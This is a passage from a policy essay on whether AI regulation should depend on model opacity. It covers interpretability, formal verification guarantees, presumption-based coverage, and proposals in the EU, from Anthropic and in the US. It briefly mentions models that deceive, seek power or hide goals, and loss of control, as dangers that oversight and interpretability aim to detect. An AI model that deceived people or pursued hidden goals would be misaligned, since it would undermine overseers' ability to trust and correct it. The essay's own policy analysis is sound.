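Under this plan, even the learned-parameters trigger might not cover the deployed system, because that system would generally not be a neural network. Exempting it would be reasonable if the proof covered the dangers the law was meant to address. But a developer might translate the network into code without proving anything about the result, and the code could run to millions of lines and be as hard to understand as the network. To keep such code under oversight, the legislature could cover any program derived from a trained model.

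*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees that don't require anyone to translate or understand the network. The approach combines a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be readable if possible, and think this may be easier than making the AI readable. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

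An opacity trigger would keep such a system under oversight no matter how strong its guarantee was, because its developers still couldn't explain it. The legislature could accept a sufficiently strong guarantee as another ground for exemption.

Any guarantee depends on the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proven safe over n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

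(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. They suggest deploying some systems for a limited period, after which each would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. An exemption from oversight could expire in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can produce such guarantees for frontier models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible and suspected that any such design would need far too much computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, though further work might help.

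The labour of writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle to formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software meets a specification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical for far more software. But developers still have to specify what they want to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

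Verification may also have a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system will be unable to settle some cases because they contain too much information. This doesn't show that any particular model is impossible to verify, and developers could choose designs that they can verify.

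### If only small models become readable

An opacity trigger would work best if developers learned to interpret small models but not frontier ones. The law would stop covering the filter, whose risk would be as low as before, but would still cover the agent. In the invented country with 10,000 automated systems, suppose developers learned to explain every system except the 100 that were both opaque and highly capable. The trigger would then be as selective as one that required both opacity and high capability. The law would stop covering one risky system along with the harmless ones, though its developers could now look for the fault.

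Current evidence points towards this future, since the most complete explanations are of very small models. How long it would last depends on whether interpretability advances faster than models grow. Suppose developers can fully explain models with 10 million parameters, and frontier models have 1 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. If the readable size grows tenfold each year and the frontier threefold, the ratio after t years is

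100,000 × (3/10)ᵗ,

which falls below 1 in the tenth year. If both grow threefold, frontier models never become readable.

A small model can still be dangerous, however. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If such a model were small enough for its developers to understand, an opacity trigger would exempt it from oversight.

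| What developers can explain | What leaves a present-opacity trigger | Has its risk fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| Some behaviours | Nothing, if the law requires a full explanation | Not applicable |
| Everything a capable model does | Filter and agent | The agent's misalignment risk, if its developers act on what they learn; its misuse risk may not fall |
| A capable model, but only through another AI | Filter, and the agent if the law counts AI tools | For the agent, only if the explanation is accurate and someone acts on it |
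| Small models only | Filter | Hardly, but it was already low |

### Should oversight end when ignorance does?

The law's scope should arguably shrink as interpretability improves, because developers' ignorance no longer justifies oversight of systems they understand. Continuing to oversee those systems would waste inspectors' time and give companies less reason to invest in interpretability. The EU excludes some long-used methods for a similar reason, but a good explanation of a system is better evidence that developers understand it than the age of its method.

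Bridge engineering offers some support for the idea that better understanding makes a technology safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But governments kept regulating bridges as engineers came to understand them better. They put much of what engineers learned into building codes, and they still send inspectors.

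The main objection to a shrinking scope is that a system remains just as capable once its developers understand it. It might even become more dangerous, because people would trust it with more. Amodei says that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes uses, including mortgage assessments in which the law requires an explanation. If developers could explain the system, banks and hospitals might start using it just as the regulator lost its authority over it. If the explanation then turned out to be wrong, the company might have no duty to report what happened.

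Each side is right about different duties. Developers have less reason to search a model for hidden goals once they can reliably read its goals. But the duties to protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents should continue, because what the model can do makes them necessary.

### Designs that don't rest everything on opacity

A rebuttable presumption lets the scope shrink only when a developer produces evidence. This works only if the regulator can decide cases quickly, as the EU's presumption about training compute illustrates. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they asked the Commission for a rapid, reliable way to contest the presumption. If 300 developers contested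 it and each case took an inspector two weeks, one inspector would need 600 weeks and a staff of 100 would need six. The experts recommended a staff of that size for the Commission's AI safety unit.

The legislature would also have to decide when an exemption gained through a successful rebuttal should lapse. The EU code requires developers to update their safety reports when a material change, such as access to additional tools, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. An exemption could lapse for similar reasons, for example if someone later connected an exempt agent to a bank account.

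Duties could instead become lighter as developers explained more, so that one discovery wouldn't end all oversight. But it is hard to measure how much they have explained. *Transparent AI* (2025) finds that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use. The share of a model's features that developers have identified would be a poor metric because it depends on an estimate of the total. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If the total were a billion, the share would be about 3%, but a developer who assumed a total of 40 million could report 75%.

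Better interpretability would make the evidence for a model's safety easier to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof that people can read and check. Level 2 is a standard set of tests, level 5 adds automated searches that examine the system's internal states, and level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. A law could reduce testing duties at each level, but it would also have to specify what the developer must prove, because a level 9 proof that an agent never spends more than $100 would not show whether it deceives people.

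The European code relies on comparisons between models rather than a measure of how well anyone understands them. Developers of the most capable models normally update their reports at least every six months, but they can skip this if they justify treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A regulator could accept interpretability evidence as part of such a comparison without setting a general minimum standard for understanding models.

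A law can also combine opacity with capability or training compute. If it covers only systems that meet both criteria, a capable system leaves its scope as soon as the developers can explain the system. If capability determines whether the law applies and opacity determines how strict the duties are, the same system stays under oversight with less strict duties.

| Design | Spam filter today | Agent today | Agent after a full explanation |
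|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of opacity | Covered | Covered | Released |
| Duties based on explanation alone | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| Opacity and capability both required | Not covered | Covered | Released |
| Capability for coverage, opacity for duties | Not covered | Full duties | Lighter duties |

The law would give the most sensible results for these systems if it used capability to decide which systems to cover and opacity to decide which duties to impose. It would not cover the filter, and it would still oversee the agent for misuse after its developers had learned to interpret it. Errors about opacity would also do less harm, because a developer who exaggerated its understanding of a model would avoid some duties but still be subject to the law. Until the regulator could measure a model's capability, it might use training compute instead.

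### Should the law require interpretability?

An opacity trigger encourages developers to study their models but doesn't require them to. In April 2025, Amodei argued against such a requirement. He hoped interpretability would become something like an MRI scan for AI, able to detect tendencies to deceive or seek power. But the methods were so undeveloped, he wrote, that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release.

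Anthropic would have had to comply with a mandate, so Amodei had an interest in opposing one. But he also said that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and a mandate might have hurt its rivals more. His argument is also strong on its merits, and it applies equally to a law triggered by opacity, because that law has to state what kind of explanation is good enough for a system to leave its scope.

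Amodei has since come to favor stricter regulation in general. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He doesn't propose requiring companies to interpret their models. He also warns against writing detailed safety requirements into law too early, because Anthropic found that low-value requirements in its own voluntary rules could take up most of the effort.

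Anthropic's framework, published the same month, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *The Frontier Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Neither the framework's thresholds nor the bill's definition would change if developers learned to interpret their models.

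Amodei bet in 2025 that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. If he is right, a law passed now could still be in force when that happens. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and a legislature could let the same agency decide when interpretability evidence is good enough to reduce a developer's duties.
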